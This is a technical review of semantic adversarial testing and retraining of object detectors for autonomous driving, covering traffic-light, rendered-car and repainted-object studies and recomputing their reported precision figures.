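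The first, distribution-guided retraining, fills gaps in the training set without searching for failures. The researchers took bright red or yellow lights from the training set and made five variants of each, with trait values spread evenly over the range where examples were scarce. This gave 475 bright red and 465 yellow lights, 940 in all.

The second uses the adversarial examples. Gou and colleagues split them at random into 3,402 for testing and 3,401 for training and validation, which may put views of the same light on both sides. (The total of 6,803 doesn't match the 6,830 successes they report earlier, and two digits may have changed places.)

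The third, expert-guided retraining, uses the same 3,401 examples plus 1,242 more that the researchers made from dark, ambiguous lights. Without constraints, the search would have made all of these lights darker and more ambiguous in much the same way. To get more variety, the researchers held dimensions 4 and 7 fixed, along with three others chosen at random, so that the search could only change the remaining dimensions to fool the detector.

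The next table gives AP on the natural test set. The scores for the retrained detectors are means over five training runs.

| Detector | Overall | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.478 | 0.752 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| Distribution-guided | 0.493 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial | 0.504 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.600 |
| Expert-guided adversarial | 0.518 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.599 |

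On the 3,402 altered lights, Gou and colleagues report AP for the base detector and the two adversarial strategies:

| Detector | Overall | Off | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.603 | 0.178 | 0.527 |
| Adversarial | 0.528 | 0.300 | 0.734 | 0.372 | 0.705 |
| Expert-guided adversarial | 0.564 | 0.349 | 0.741 | 0.440 | 0.724 |

Expert-guided retraining has the best overall AP on both tests, having raised it from 0.368 to 0.564 on the adversarial test and from 0.478 to 0.518 on the natural one. The results for individual colours don't support the conclusion, suggested by the overall figures, that robustness improved without a loss of natural accuracy.

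### Recomputing the averages

The two overall columns average different sets of scores. The adversarial overall score is the mean of the four class scores. For the base detector, (0.165 + 0.603 + 0.178 + 0.527) / 4 = 0.368. The paper gives no natural score for "off", but the natural overall scores match a four-class mean if "off" counts as zero: for the base detector, (0 + 0.752 + 0.560 + 0.599) / 4 = 0.478. The same calculation reproduces all four natural overall scores to three decimals. Gou and colleagues don't explain the calculation, but Bosch's scoreboard supports this reading because it lists an AP of 0.00 for "off" for both detectors that have per-class scores and includes the zero in their means.

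The zero lowers every natural score by a quarter, and the adversarial scores include no such zero. A fairer comparison uses only green, yellow and red for both sets of scores. The last two columns below are calculated from the published tables and don't appear in the paper.

| Detector | Natural, published | Adversarial, published | Natural, three colours | Adversarial, three colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
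| Base | 0.478 | 0.368 | 0.637 | 0.436 |
| Adversarial | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.671 | 0.604 |
| Expert-guided adversarial | 0.518 | 0.564 | 0.691 | 0.635 |

Over the three colours, the base detector's accuracy is 0.201 lower on altered lights than on natural ones, nearly twice the gap of 0.110 in the published scores. Retraining narrows the three-colour gap to 0.067 with ordinary adversarial training and to 0.056 with the expert-guided kind. In the published scores, the retrained detectors appear to do better on altered lights than on natural ones, which would be odd.

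Even the corrected gap reflects a difference in location as well as the alterations, because the altered lights come from the training roads and the natural ones from another street. The base detector had found all 3,402 lights before the search altered them, so its AP on the unaltered versions was probably well above its 0.637 on the natural test set. If so, the alterations lowered its AP by more than 0.201. Testing the detector on the same 3,402 lights in their original form would have measured the drop directly.

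The gain in natural accuracy also has a weakness, since it comes entirely from yellow lights. Expert-guided retraining raised AP for yellow by 0.198, left red unchanged, and lowered green by 0.036. The overall score is a mean over four classes, so yellow contributed about +0.050 and green −0.009, which together account for the published gain of 0.040.

Yellow lights make up a quarter of that mean but only 154 of about 13,500 test lights. The test video runs at 15.6 frames per second, so they appear in at most ten seconds of footage, and less if several were visible at once. The 154 labels must therefore be successive views of a small number of real lights. The standard deviation of 0.022 over the five training runs shows that retraining reliably helps on these frames, but it doesn't measure how the detector would do on yellow lights at other junctions.

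Weighting each colour by its number of test lights changes the ranking of the strategies. Calculated again from the published figures, the weighted scores are 0.687 for the base detector, 0.703 for distribution-guided retraining, 0.678 for adversarial retraining and 0.669 for expert-guided retraining. Expert-guided retraining, which has the best published score, now ranks last, and distribution-guided retraining, which simply added 940 bright red and yellow lights, ranks first. The count-weighted average isn't necessarily the right one, because yellow lights matter for safety far beyond their share of the frames, as a driver has only a few seconds to decide whether to stop. But the overall AP alone doesn't show that expert-guided retraining lost some accuracy on green lights, the most common class, but gained a lot on the rarest.

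### Why the base detector doesn't score zero

The base detector had an adversarial AP of 0.368 even though every altered light in the test fooled it, because the search and the score are based on different definitions of failure. The search stops as soon as the detector's confidence drops below 0.5, and since it moves in small steps, it probably leaves many lights just below that value. AP depends only on how detections are ranked, so a correct box with a confidence of 0.49 still counts in full if few false ones rank above it.

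Suppose a detector finds three lights with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and also returns one false detection at 0.60. Its AP is 1.00. The search then alters the lights until their confidences fall to 0.49, 0.47 and 0.42. The false detection now ranks first, and AP falls to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64. A car that ignores detections below 0.5 would miss all three lights and react to the false detection.

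Scenes with several lights may also have contributed. The training images average about two lights each. Gou and colleagues test every altered light in its full original scene but do not say whether the unaltered lights in that scene count towards the score.

The adversarial AP of the retrained detectors is hard to translate into missed lights for the same reason. The rise from 0.368 to 0.564 shows that the altered lights now rank higher among the detections, but not how many of them are back above 0.5. Recall at that threshold would have been zero for the base detector by construction, and recall after retraining would have shown the testing department what share of the lights a car could now detect.

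### How far the gains show robustness

The same decoder produced the altered lights for both training and testing, so they probably share its blur and the traces of blending. A detector can learn to recognise lights despite these flaws without getting better at detecting dark or oddly coloured lights on the road. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that training on corruptions resembling those in the test brought gains that shrank on dissimilar ones. The best check available in the paper is the natural test set, where only yellow lights show a gain. Scoring photographs of real dark and ambiguous lights separately would have been a more direct test.

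The study also did not repeat the search on the retrained detectors, so they may still fail after small changes other than those that fooled the base detector. Repeating it on each one would have shown whether failures had become harder to find, for example through a success rate below 93.7% or a higher mean robustness score.

It is also unclear how much the specialists' choices added. The expert-guided detector trained on 1,242 (37%) more altered lights than the plain adversarial one. Gou and colleagues attribute its lead of 0.036 in adversarial AP to the specialists' insight, but they didn't train a detector with 1,242 extra examples from randomly chosen lights. They also don't report results for a detector given another round of training on the original images alone, which would show how much of the improvement comes simply from more training.

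Distribution-guided retraining has a different problem, which is that the choice of what to add to the training data depended on the test results. The specialists learned from the natural test set that bright red lights were scarce in the training data, made more of them, and measured the improvement on the same test set, though no test image entered the training data. The gain for red, from 0.599 to 0.643, is large compared with the spread of 0.009 between training runs, and red lights are common in the test set. Only new recordings could show whether the gain would carry over to another road.

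### What the specialists could act on

The two main weak spots need different remedies. The training set has too few bright red lights, so Bosch can look for more. Gou and colleagues suggest searching a large pool of existing recordings for such lights, or sending cars out to record in the right lighting. Either way, annotators only have to look at scenes likely to contain them.

The training data already contained many dark and ambiguous lights, and the detector still had trouble with them, so more recordings of the same kind may help less. The specialists' notes on distance, shadow and obstruction narrow down what to record, and the altered examples are another way to add variety. A single frame may contain too little information for any detector to read some of these lights, in which case the car has to rely on other frames as it gets closer.

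The four specialists said VATLD was good for finding weak spots and that the visual summaries were its most useful feature. They found some displays, particularly the gradient maps, "overwhelming", and asked for a way to track quality across datasets and versions of a model. Two of the four had contributed to the research, so their feedback is weak evidence that other testing teams would benefit. The department has also used the system on production data and detectors, but the results are confidential.

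Gou and colleagues name three limits of their study. They tested only traffic lights. Users need elaborate charts to work out what each of the 32 numbers means. The method also alters only the light, although they argue that most detectors rely on local features. It therefore can't be used to find failures caused by the rest of the scene, such as a row of red shop signs behind the light.

### From traffic lights to pedestrians and lost cargo

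A later Bosch project with several of the same researchers took up two of these limits. *Where Can We Help?* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studied how models recognise pedestrians and lost cargo on the road using semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The learned description covers an object's position, size and aspect ratio relative to the scene, rather than colour and darkness. The search alters these spatial traits to find places and sizes at which the model misses the object. He and colleagues report that the findings helped them improve the models for both pedestrians and cargo.

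Bosch has also sought patents on the approach. In April 2022 it received one for the search, *Semantic adversarial generation based function testing method in autonomous driving*, which covers a system with a camera and an encoder that describes an object's attributes. Another application, Wang, Gou and colleagues' *Concept-based Adversarial Generation Method With Steerable And Diverse Semantics*, describes a search through several sets of traits, each tied to a concept.

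## Re-rendered cars: the SqueezeDet experiments

The VATLD search altered only one traffic light in the picture. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Wisconsin wanted to alter the scene, for example by moving a car, turning it or changing its shape. They worked mostly with SqueezeDet, a small, fast detector designed for autonomous driving. They also repeated the search after retraining and controlled for the damage that rendering does to a picture, two checks that the VATLD study lacks.

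### Mistakes that matter to the car

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue that a search for a network's mistakes should favour changes that could arise on a road and mistakes that could endanger the car. Their example is an emergency braking system that must keep the car more than 2 metres from the obstacle ahead and uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. They analyse the system once with a network that is always right and once with a network that is always wrong. The real network's mistakes can only break the 2-metre requirement in situations where the car is safe with the first network and unsafe with the second, so the search can skip all other situations.

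They tried this on synthetic images in which they varied a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness. An image classifier failed on a car that was too far away to be a hazard, and also on a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road. Only the second mistake could lead to a collision, but AP counts two missed cars the same way.

In the same month, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used "semantic" for a simpler change in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They randomly shifted the hue and saturation of small everyday pictures, which leaves the objects recognisable to people, but a standard classifier got only 5.7% of the resulting adversarial images right.

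### Training on scenes where the detector failed

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built an image generator to find SqueezeDet's failures and add them to its training data. The generator pastes one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, onto one of 35 road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers describe each image, including the background, the position of each car, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole image. For every background, a person marks the part of the road where cars can be placed and how large they should look at its near and far ends. The program places each car itself, so the correct bounding boxes are exact.

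A picture counts as a failure, or counterexample, if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 0.75, so missing one of three cars is enough. The researchers then compute mean precision and mean recall over all pictures. They call the first "average precision", but it differs from the AP of the earlier sections because it ignores the ranking of detections.

SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 random images from the generator, scored 0.985 for precision and 0.984 for recall on 750 others. In one run, it failed on 103 of 10,000 random scenes, about 1%. The researchers collected 1,500 failures using each of four methods of choosing scenes, then put half into the training data and half into a test set. The table shows results on a test set that mixes failures from all four methods.

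| Added to the training data | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| Failures from uniform random sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| Failures from random sampling with a minimum difference between scenes | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| Failures from evenly spread sampling | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| Failures from sampling that concentrates on weak spots | 0.784 | 0.787 |

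Evenly spread sampling did best overall, and Dreossi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of its scenes. It was also the slowest, at 92 seconds per failure compared with 30 for uniform sampling.

All four sets of failures raised precision more than the altered copies did, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing failures, because the failures are also new scenes, while the copies show the same cars on the same roads as before. Adding 750 new scenes chosen at random to the training data, including the many the detector already handles, would have shown how much of the gain came from new scenes alone.

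### Repeating the search after retraining

The researchers also searched for failures of the retrained detector, added half of them to the training data, and repeated the process. For the first two rounds, the table gives the mean precision of the detector they attacked in the next search, and for the third, that of the most precise of the four versions.

| Detector | Original test | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
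|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.985 | 0.696 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | – |
| After round 2 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| After round 3 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |

The score on the original test rose slightly in each round. After one round, precision on the first set of failures had risen from 0.696 to 0.820, but the same detector scored only 0.592 on the new failures, which a tester who stopped at that point would have missed. The third search found scenes on which the detector did even worse.

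Failures became harder to find. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers gave up on a fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign of increasing assurance. That seems reasonable for scenes the generator can make, but it provides little evidence about cars or roads outside the generator's library.

### Looking for patterns in the failures

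Dreossi and colleagues record the settings of every failure in an error table, along with features such as the car's model and the type of road, so that a developer can see what the failures have in common. In one set of 500 failures, a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. In another set, the most frequent models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all of them full of detail.

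When the researchers restricted the generator to settings selected using the table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, more than three times as many as with uniform sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen this way brought precision to 0.766 and recall to 0.881 on the mixed test, about the same as retraining on 750 failures from uniform sampling.

The paper's analysis of numerical settings such as brightness is harder to trust. It finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. The paper first explains that a large spread in one setting means the detector fails whatever that setting's value, but then draws the opposite conclusion from large values, that the detector is sensitive to the setting. The counts of cars and backgrounds don't have this problem, although a count reveals a weakness only if that combination of car and background is more common among failures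 than among all generated scenes.

*VERIFAI* (2019) built the same loop into a general toolkit for testing systems that use machine learning. Its users can get new training pictures by sampling the error table at random, choosing the failures most similar to one another, or generating pictures from the pattern of numerical settings.

### SADA: learning where a detector fails

In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) used a different method to search rendered scenes. They placed a single object in a 3D model of a city and described the scene with eight numbers, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. They tested the detector YOLOv3 and counted it as fooled if its confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or lower.

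For each of 12 object classes, they rendered 20,000 random scenes and kept the 100 settings with the lowest confidence. A pair of neural networks then learned to produce new settings that resemble these 100. Averaged over the classes, YOLOv3 failed on 80.5% of the scenes made from the new settings, compared with 45.7% for random settings. Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method when each test takes a lot of time or computation, reached 56.1%.

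The output shows the whole region in which the detector fails, which helps with diagnosis. For most objects, the difficult views were from above and either behind or in front. The researchers photographed a toy car from one of these angles under matching light, and YOLOv3 made the same mistake. The 45.7% for random settings suggests that many of the scenes were unusual to begin with, so neither figure estimates how often the detector would fail on a road. SADA also builds its scenes from scratch, so a tester who already has labelled driving pictures may prefer to find a small change that makes the detector fail on one of them.

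### Following the gradient through a renderer

Jain and colleagues (2019), a group that again included Jha and Seshia, searched for such changes. They used Virtual KITTI, a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes, so even their unaltered pictures are graphics and not recordings. The search has three steps:

1. A program called 3D-SDN takes the picture apart into a description of the scene, which includes each car's colour, position, orientation and three-dimensional shape, as well as the weather and the foliage.
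2. The search changes some of these numbers in the direction that increases SqueezeDet's error.
3. The program renders the changed description as a new picture.

The second step works because the renderer is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how every pixel responds to a small change in any of the numbers. Write g for the gradient of the detector's error, with one value per pixel, and J for the table of pixel responses. The update for the scene description θ is then:

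new θ = θ + α × sign(Jᵀg)

Here α is the step size, and Jᵀg combines g and J into one value per scene number. In a made-up example with only two pixels, g = (0.1, 0.3). If moving the car right changes the pixels by +2 and −1, the effect on the error is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1. If turning the car changes them by 0 and +3, the effect is 3 × 0.3 = +0.9. The search therefore moves the car left and turns it. The sign function discards the sizes of these effects, so each scene number changes by its own fixed step. The search repeats this update several times.

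Finding the direction takes a single calculation instead of VATLD's 512 runs of the detector, but the tester needs this kind of renderer and access to the detector's internals. Jain and colleagues aimed the search at the part of SqueezeDet's error that measures how wrong its confidence scores are.

### Separating the renderer from the change

As with VATLD's rebuilt traffic lights, turning a picture into a description and rendering it again leaves flaws that could make a detector fail even if nobody changes the description.

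Jain and colleagues therefore re-rendered all 6,339 training pictures without altering the scenes, and retrained SqueezeDet on the results. Their baseline is this detector's score on unaltered pictures that were also re-rendered. The altered and unaltered pictures both contain the renderer's usual flaws, so these flaws can't explain the difference in scores.

The control can't account for flaws that appear only when something changes, such as the piece of road the program has to invent after moving a car. Survey respondents rated the pictures' realism at only 4.74 out of 10 on average. The experiment shows how the changes affect a detector adapted to re-rendered graphics, and their effect on a detector that works with camera images may differ.

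### Small changes that only hurt together

Jain and colleagues first screened the possible changes on 50 examples per combination. SqueezeDet's mAP on the unaltered scenes was 99.4 out of 100.

| What the search could change | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 |
| Colour | 99.5 |
| Weather | 98.8 |
| Foliage | 99.7 |
| Position | 99.2 |
| Orientation | 98.2 |
| Shape | 98.7 |
| Orientation and shape | 98.7 |
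| Position and shape | 80.8 |
| Position and orientation | 82.0 |
| Position, orientation and shape | 65.9 |

No single change lowered the detector's score by more than 1.2 points. Changing position, orientation and shape together lowered it by 33.5 points, although their separate losses add up to only 2.1. A tester who varied one factor at a time would have concluded that the detector was robust to all six. Colour had no effect here, unlike in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment, but the result depends on the step sizes, which Jain and colleagues kept small enough for the images to look acceptable.

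The main test combined changes to position, orientation and shape on 882 examples. mAP fell from 85.95 to 57.78, while recall hardly changed. The baseline mAP is about 13 points lower than in the screening, so the 50 screening examples must have been unusually easy. Single changes might do more damage on harder scenes.

### Whether the old boxes still fit

The altered scenes kept the bounding boxes from the original images, even though the cars had moved, turned and changed shape. If a car no longer fills its old box, a detector that finds the car perfectly can still lose credit, and part of the 28-point drop would come from label error.

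Such an error could even produce the pattern in the screening. Suppose a car's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and a detection needs an IoU of 0.7, as the KITTI benchmark requires for cars. If the car shifts sideways by 6 pixels, a perfect detection has an IoU of 0.74 with the old box and still counts. If the car's height instead shrinks by 2 pixels, the IoU is 0.90. With both changes, the IoU falls to 0.67, and the perfect detection counts as wrong.

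Jain and colleagues chose the step sizes after three people had inspected the images, and considered the changes small enough to keep the original bounding boxes. Two of their results suggest that label error was not the main cause of the drop in performance.

Recall is one piece of evidence against widespread label error. A car whose old box no longer matches any detection counts as missed, so such error should lower recall. In the screening, recall stayed at 100 while mAP fell to 65.9, as one would expect if the detector still found the cars but ranked false detections above them. This evidence would be weaker if recall were computed with a looser overlap threshold than mAP, as it is in some evaluation programs.

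The other is a test with a second detector, YOLOv3, trained on real driving pictures. When the researchers ran it on scenes that the search had altered to fool SqueezeDet, its mAP fell only from 91.28 to 87.50. Wrong labels should lower the score of any detector that places its boxes well, so unless the evaluation was more lenient for YOLOv3, label error probably accounts for a few points of SqueezeDet's drop rather than most of it. YOLOv3's small drop also shows that the altered scenes were closely tailored to the base SqueezeDet model.

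Neither result is conclusive. The scene description contains each car's new position and shape, so recomputing the boxes from it and rescoring the detector would have answered the question directly. Dreossi and colleagues' generator avoids the problem because it creates the boxes along with the pictures.

### Retraining on altered scenes and on altered pixels

Jain and colleagues then retrained SqueezeDet with 1,547 altered scenes, in one case mixed with unaltered pictures and in the other alone.

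| Detector | mAP on altered scenes | mAP on unaltered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 57.78 | 85.95 |
| Altered and unaltered scenes mixed | 72.76 | 84.73 |
| Altered scenes alone | 72.63 | 79.1 |

Both detectors gained about 15 points on altered scenes. On unaltered scenes, the detector with mixed training lost 1.2 points, while the one trained only on altered scenes lost almost 7. Mixed training is therefore clearly better, though the detector trained that way still scored 12 points lower on altered scenes than on unaltered ones.

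Retraining on pixel perturbations didn't help, with scores of 56.7 and 55.35 against 57.78 for the detector without it. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that training classifiers on altered images helped most when those images resembled the test images. The result also makes it less likely that the 15-point gain came simply from more training. But if the old boxes are somewhat wrong, some of the gain may come from learning to draw boxes where the cars used to be, because the training and test scenes share the same kind of error.

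A later version of the paper describes the same retraining less favourably, with a gain of 7 points on altered scenes and a loss of 15 on unaltered ones. These figures come from comparing the retrained detector's scores of 72.76 and 84.73 with the screening scores of 65.9 and 99.4, which were measured on the 50 easy examples. The appropriate baselines are those from the main test, which give the gain of 15 points and the loss of 1.2.

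The later version's experiments with image classifiers show a more serious problem. After the researchers retrained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on altered objects, it scored 0.936 on altered objects made against the original network, but 0.797 when they repeated the search against the retrained network. For ResNet-50, the scores were 0.946 and 0.5. The repeated searches used a smaller test set, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. SqueezeDet's 72.76 probably overstates its robustness in the same way if, as the comparison with 57.78 implies, it comes from scenes made before the retraining.

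## Repainted objects checked by human judges

Jain and colleagues concluded that their altered cars still matched their labels after three people inspected the images, and Gou and colleagues describe no such check for their traffic lights. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020) searched for new colours and textures that make a detector fail on an object, then asked independent judges whether the repainted object still matched its label. Their adversarial test sets consist of everyday photographs from COCO. They used driving images only in experiments that retrained detectors on altered objects.

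### Separating shape from appearance

The detector under test is YOLOv3, trained on COCO's 80 classes. Shetty and colleagues built a synthesiser from three neural networks to repaint objects without changing their pose. A shape encoder divides an object into 15 parts and maps where each part lies in the picture. An appearance encoder describes each part with a list of 256 numbers. A decoder paints an object from a map and a set of lists, which can come from two different objects. For example, it can combine the map of one bus with the lists of another to paint a bus with the first one's pose and the second one's colours.

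The method works only if the map of parts contains no colour information. The researchers therefore force each entry in the map to be 0 or 1, so the map can hold little besides layout. Earlier synthesisers described each part as a blurred ellipse, which is good enough for depicting people but too crude for buses and bicycles.

### Why the search may only mix real appearances

A search that could change the appearance numbers freely would soon reach values that the decoder never met in training. The decoder would then paint something unreal, and a detector's failure on it would be no evidence about real objects. Shetty and colleagues prevent this by drawing several real objects of the same class from the dataset, which they call templates, and allowing only mixtures of their appearances:

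appearance of part k = α₁ₖV₁ₖ + α₂ₖV₂ₖ + … + αₙₖVₙₖ

Here V₁ₖ is the list for part k in the first template, and α₁ₖ is its weight. The weights for each part are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. Suppose one of the 256 numbers for a car door is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three templates. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.43, and any allowed weights give a result from 0.2 to 0.9.

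The restriction also limits which numbers can occur together. If two numbers are (0, 1) in one template and (1, 0) in another, a mixture can reach (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, 1), even though each number can reach 1 separately. VATLD's budget limits each trait separately, so it does not restrict combinations in this way.

Repainting can still produce an implausible object. The average of two real appearances isn't always realistic, and because each part has its own weights, a car can end up with the bonnet of one template and the doors of another.

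For each photograph, the search goes through these steps:

1. The program removes the object and fills the gap with invented background.
2. The synthesiser paints the object in its original shape with a mixture of the templates' appearances, and the program pastes it into the gap.
3. YOLOv3 processes the picture, and the program calculates how each weight affects the detector's error.
4. The program adjusts the weights to increase the error and returns to step 2.

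The search makes ten such adjustments and keeps the version with the largest error. As in Jain and colleagues' method, the program uses only the direction of each effect, not its size. Shetty, Fritz and Schiele's *Supplementary Material* explains that YOLOv3 is often so confident that the gradients are tiny, so a search that used their full size would get stuck.

The error has two parts:

error = λ × objectness error + (1 − λ) × class error

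Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. With λ = 1, the search rewards only making the detector miss the object, while lower values also reward making it misclassify the object. In some versions, the search can also move and resize the object.

### The loss on 37,000 photographs

Shetty and colleagues made three adversarial test sets of 37,000 images each from COCO training photographs. They chose objects at random, leaving out those smaller than 32 pixels or larger than 30% of the image. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the share of objects for which YOLOv3's confidence fell.

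| What the search changed | mAP | Confidence fell: altered objects | Confidence fell: other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | – | – |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 75.0% | 58.6% |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 77.7% | 59.3% |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 77.1% | 61.5% |

In the last result, mAP fell by 34.7 points from 81.2, a drop of 43%. The paper calls this a 57% drop, but 57% is the share of the original mAP that remained. Shetty (2021) repeats the figure in his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Content Manipulation for Analyzing and Improving Model Robustness*.

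The paper counts any fall in confidence, however small, as a success for the search. Random fluctuation alone would have lowered the confidence in about half of the untouched objects, so 59% is a weak effect. The researchers attribute it to altered objects partly covering their neighbours, or to the detector misclassifying an altered object and, as a result, misinterpreting the rest of the scene.

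YOLOv3 had trained on these photographs, so its starting score of 81.2 isn't a natural accuracy. It scored 46.1 on COCO images it hadn't seen. It may recognise many objects in the training images partly from memorised details, and repainting removes those details whether or not a search chose the new colours. The synthesiser's flaws could also lower the score.

The paper has no test set repainted with random mixtures, which would have separated the effect of the search from these other causes. It does show three searches step by step, and before the first adjustment in each, YOLOv3 was at least as confident in the repainted object as in the original: 0.91 against 0.89 for a bird, 0.93 against 0.82 for a dog, and 1.0 for both versions of a ball. Repainting alone may therefore do little damage, though three chosen examples are weak evidence.

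Shetty and colleagues also compared their search with a pixel perturbation inside one object's box. They report that changing each pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale lowered mAP to 58.7, about the same drop as from changing one object's appearance and position.

### What the judges were asked

The human study used 250 real objects and 250 whose appearance the search had altered. Each judge saw a picture with a red box around one object and decided whether the object belonged to a named class. If so, the judge rated how typical it looked, from 1 for very unusual to 5 for very typical. The instructions gave a yellow banana as an example of a 5, a green one as a 3 and a purple one as a 1. Judges were also instructed not to base their answers on whether the picture looked synthetic. Three people judged each object, and the result was decided by majority vote.

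| Objects | Label judged correct |
|---|---|
| Real | 99% |
| Altered | 93% |
| Extra objects with shuffled labels | 11% |

The extra objects were there to catch careless judges. With 250 altered objects, the share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 11%, even if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty.

The form of the question may have made the result look better than it should. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' answers with and without a proposed class. Proposing a class raised the probability that annotators chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 4.5 for animals. They found no such bias on KITTI, a driving dataset. Shetty and colleagues' judges didn't accept every label, but a random label is much easier to reject than "cow" for an animal that has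 come to look somewhat like a horse.

Other researchers have instead asked people to choose the class themselves. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) did this with pictures from five programs that generate tests for image classifiers. One of these programs, Sinvad, randomly changes a learned description of the picture without restricting the changes to a single class. People recognised 90% of its altered house numbers as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Two automatic checks had passed all the altered house numbers, because such checks only compare a picture with the training data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used the same method, with 364 people choosing the classes and no automatic checks.

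A digit's shape determines which digit it is, so a search that can change the shape can easily change the label. Shetty and colleagues keep each object's shape fixed and take every appearance from the same class, which probably explains much of the difference between 93% and 9%.

The judges rated most real objects 4 or 5 for typicality, while the altered ones tended to score between 2 and 3. YOLOv3 detected about 70% of the real objects rated 5. For real objects with lower ratings, the paper reports that it detected only 35–40% of those rated 1 to 3, while the supplement gives 20–25% for those rated 2 or 3. Few real objects had such low ratings, so these percentages are imprecise. Some of the objects were also hard to see, which is a different problem from having an unusual colour.

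The ratings support the researchers' view that the search finds rare-looking objects that people can still recognise. But the judges saw no objects that the synthesiser had repainted without a search, so it is unclear how much of the strangeness comes from the synthesiser.

### How much of the loss wrong labels could explain

If 7% of the altered objects have wrong labels, some of YOLOv3's apparent errors are correct answers. The possible effect on mAP depends on how many objects the search altered. The paper reports that, in the first adversarial set, confidence fell for 75.0% of altered objects, 58.6% of the others, and 61.1% overall, which implies that the search altered only about 15% of the objects.

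In a hypothetical class of 100 objects, a detector that finds 81 in the real photographs with no false detections has an AP of 0.81. If 15 of the objects are altered, a 7% error rate means about one wrong label. If the detector reports that object as the class it now resembles, the original class loses a correct detection. It also gains a false one if a mislabeled object from another class now resembles the original class. AP then falls to 0.79 if the false detection is in the middle of the ranking and to 0.76 if it is first. Wrong labels would therefore account for 2 to 5 points of the measured 18.8-point loss.

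However, the share of altered objects may be much higher in some classes, and mAP weights all classes equally. In the extreme case, all 100 objects are altered and seven labels are wrong. If the seven false detections are spread evenly through the ranking, AP falls to about 0.68. This 13-point loss is still smaller than the measured one. Wrong labels could explain the entire loss only if the false detections also ranked above most of the correct ones, which is unlikely. Wrong labels therefore probably explain a minor part of the drop.

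Wrong labels matter more to a developer who studies individual failures. They are likely to be concentrated among those failures, since an altered cow that people take for a horse may well look like a horse to the detector. If YOLOv3 failed on a quarter of the altered objects and all the wrong labels were in that quarter, 28% of the apparent failures would be label errors. Shetty and colleagues don't report the judges' answers separately for the objects the detector got wrong.

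The judges also saw only objects with a changed appearance, so the 93% doesn't apply to the two test sets in which objects moved. A moved object can hide a neighbour whose label remains in the test set, and no detector could find a neighbour that is completely hidden.

### Four kinds of failure

Shetty and colleagues looked through the pictures that fooled YOLOv3 and describe four ways in which the search succeeded:

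- **Camouflage:** the object takes on the colours of its background, and the detector misses it. Examples include a stop sign and a fire hydrant.
- **Occlusion:** the object moves in front of another one, which the detector then misses.
- **Appearance:** a change of colour or texture leads to the wrong class. A cow becomes a horse, and a person becomes a dog after a small change in hue.
- **Context:** a changed appearance fits the surroundings better than it fits the object. A dog that turns white near some sheep becomes a sheep.

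They don't say how often each kind occurred. The distinction is still useful because a developer could address appearance failures by training on more varied colours, and context failures by training on familiar objects in unusual surroundings. Some failures are also more serious for driving than others. In one of the supplement's examples, the detector mistakes a repainted car for a truck, but the vehicle could still brake for it. If the detector missed a camouflaged stop sign, the vehicle would have no detection to respond to.

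Real stop signs come in unusual colours. Shetty motivates his thesis with the possibility that a self-driving car encounters a black one, and shows photographs of unusual signs alongside one that the synthesiser made. Someone could also cause this kind of failure on purpose. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes edits to a vehicle's appearance meant to hide it from detectors, and includes a test with a 3D-printed model car.

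### Retraining against a real-data control

For retraining, the researchers altered objects in the training photographs and added the edited images to the original data. They trained the last two layers of YOLOv3 for another 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They also gave a control detector the same extra training on real images only, a comparison the VATLD study lacks.

The table gives mAP on three sets of real photographs: COCO's own test images, PASCAL VOC, and UnRel, which shows objects in unusual situations.

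| Training | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Control: more training on real images | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
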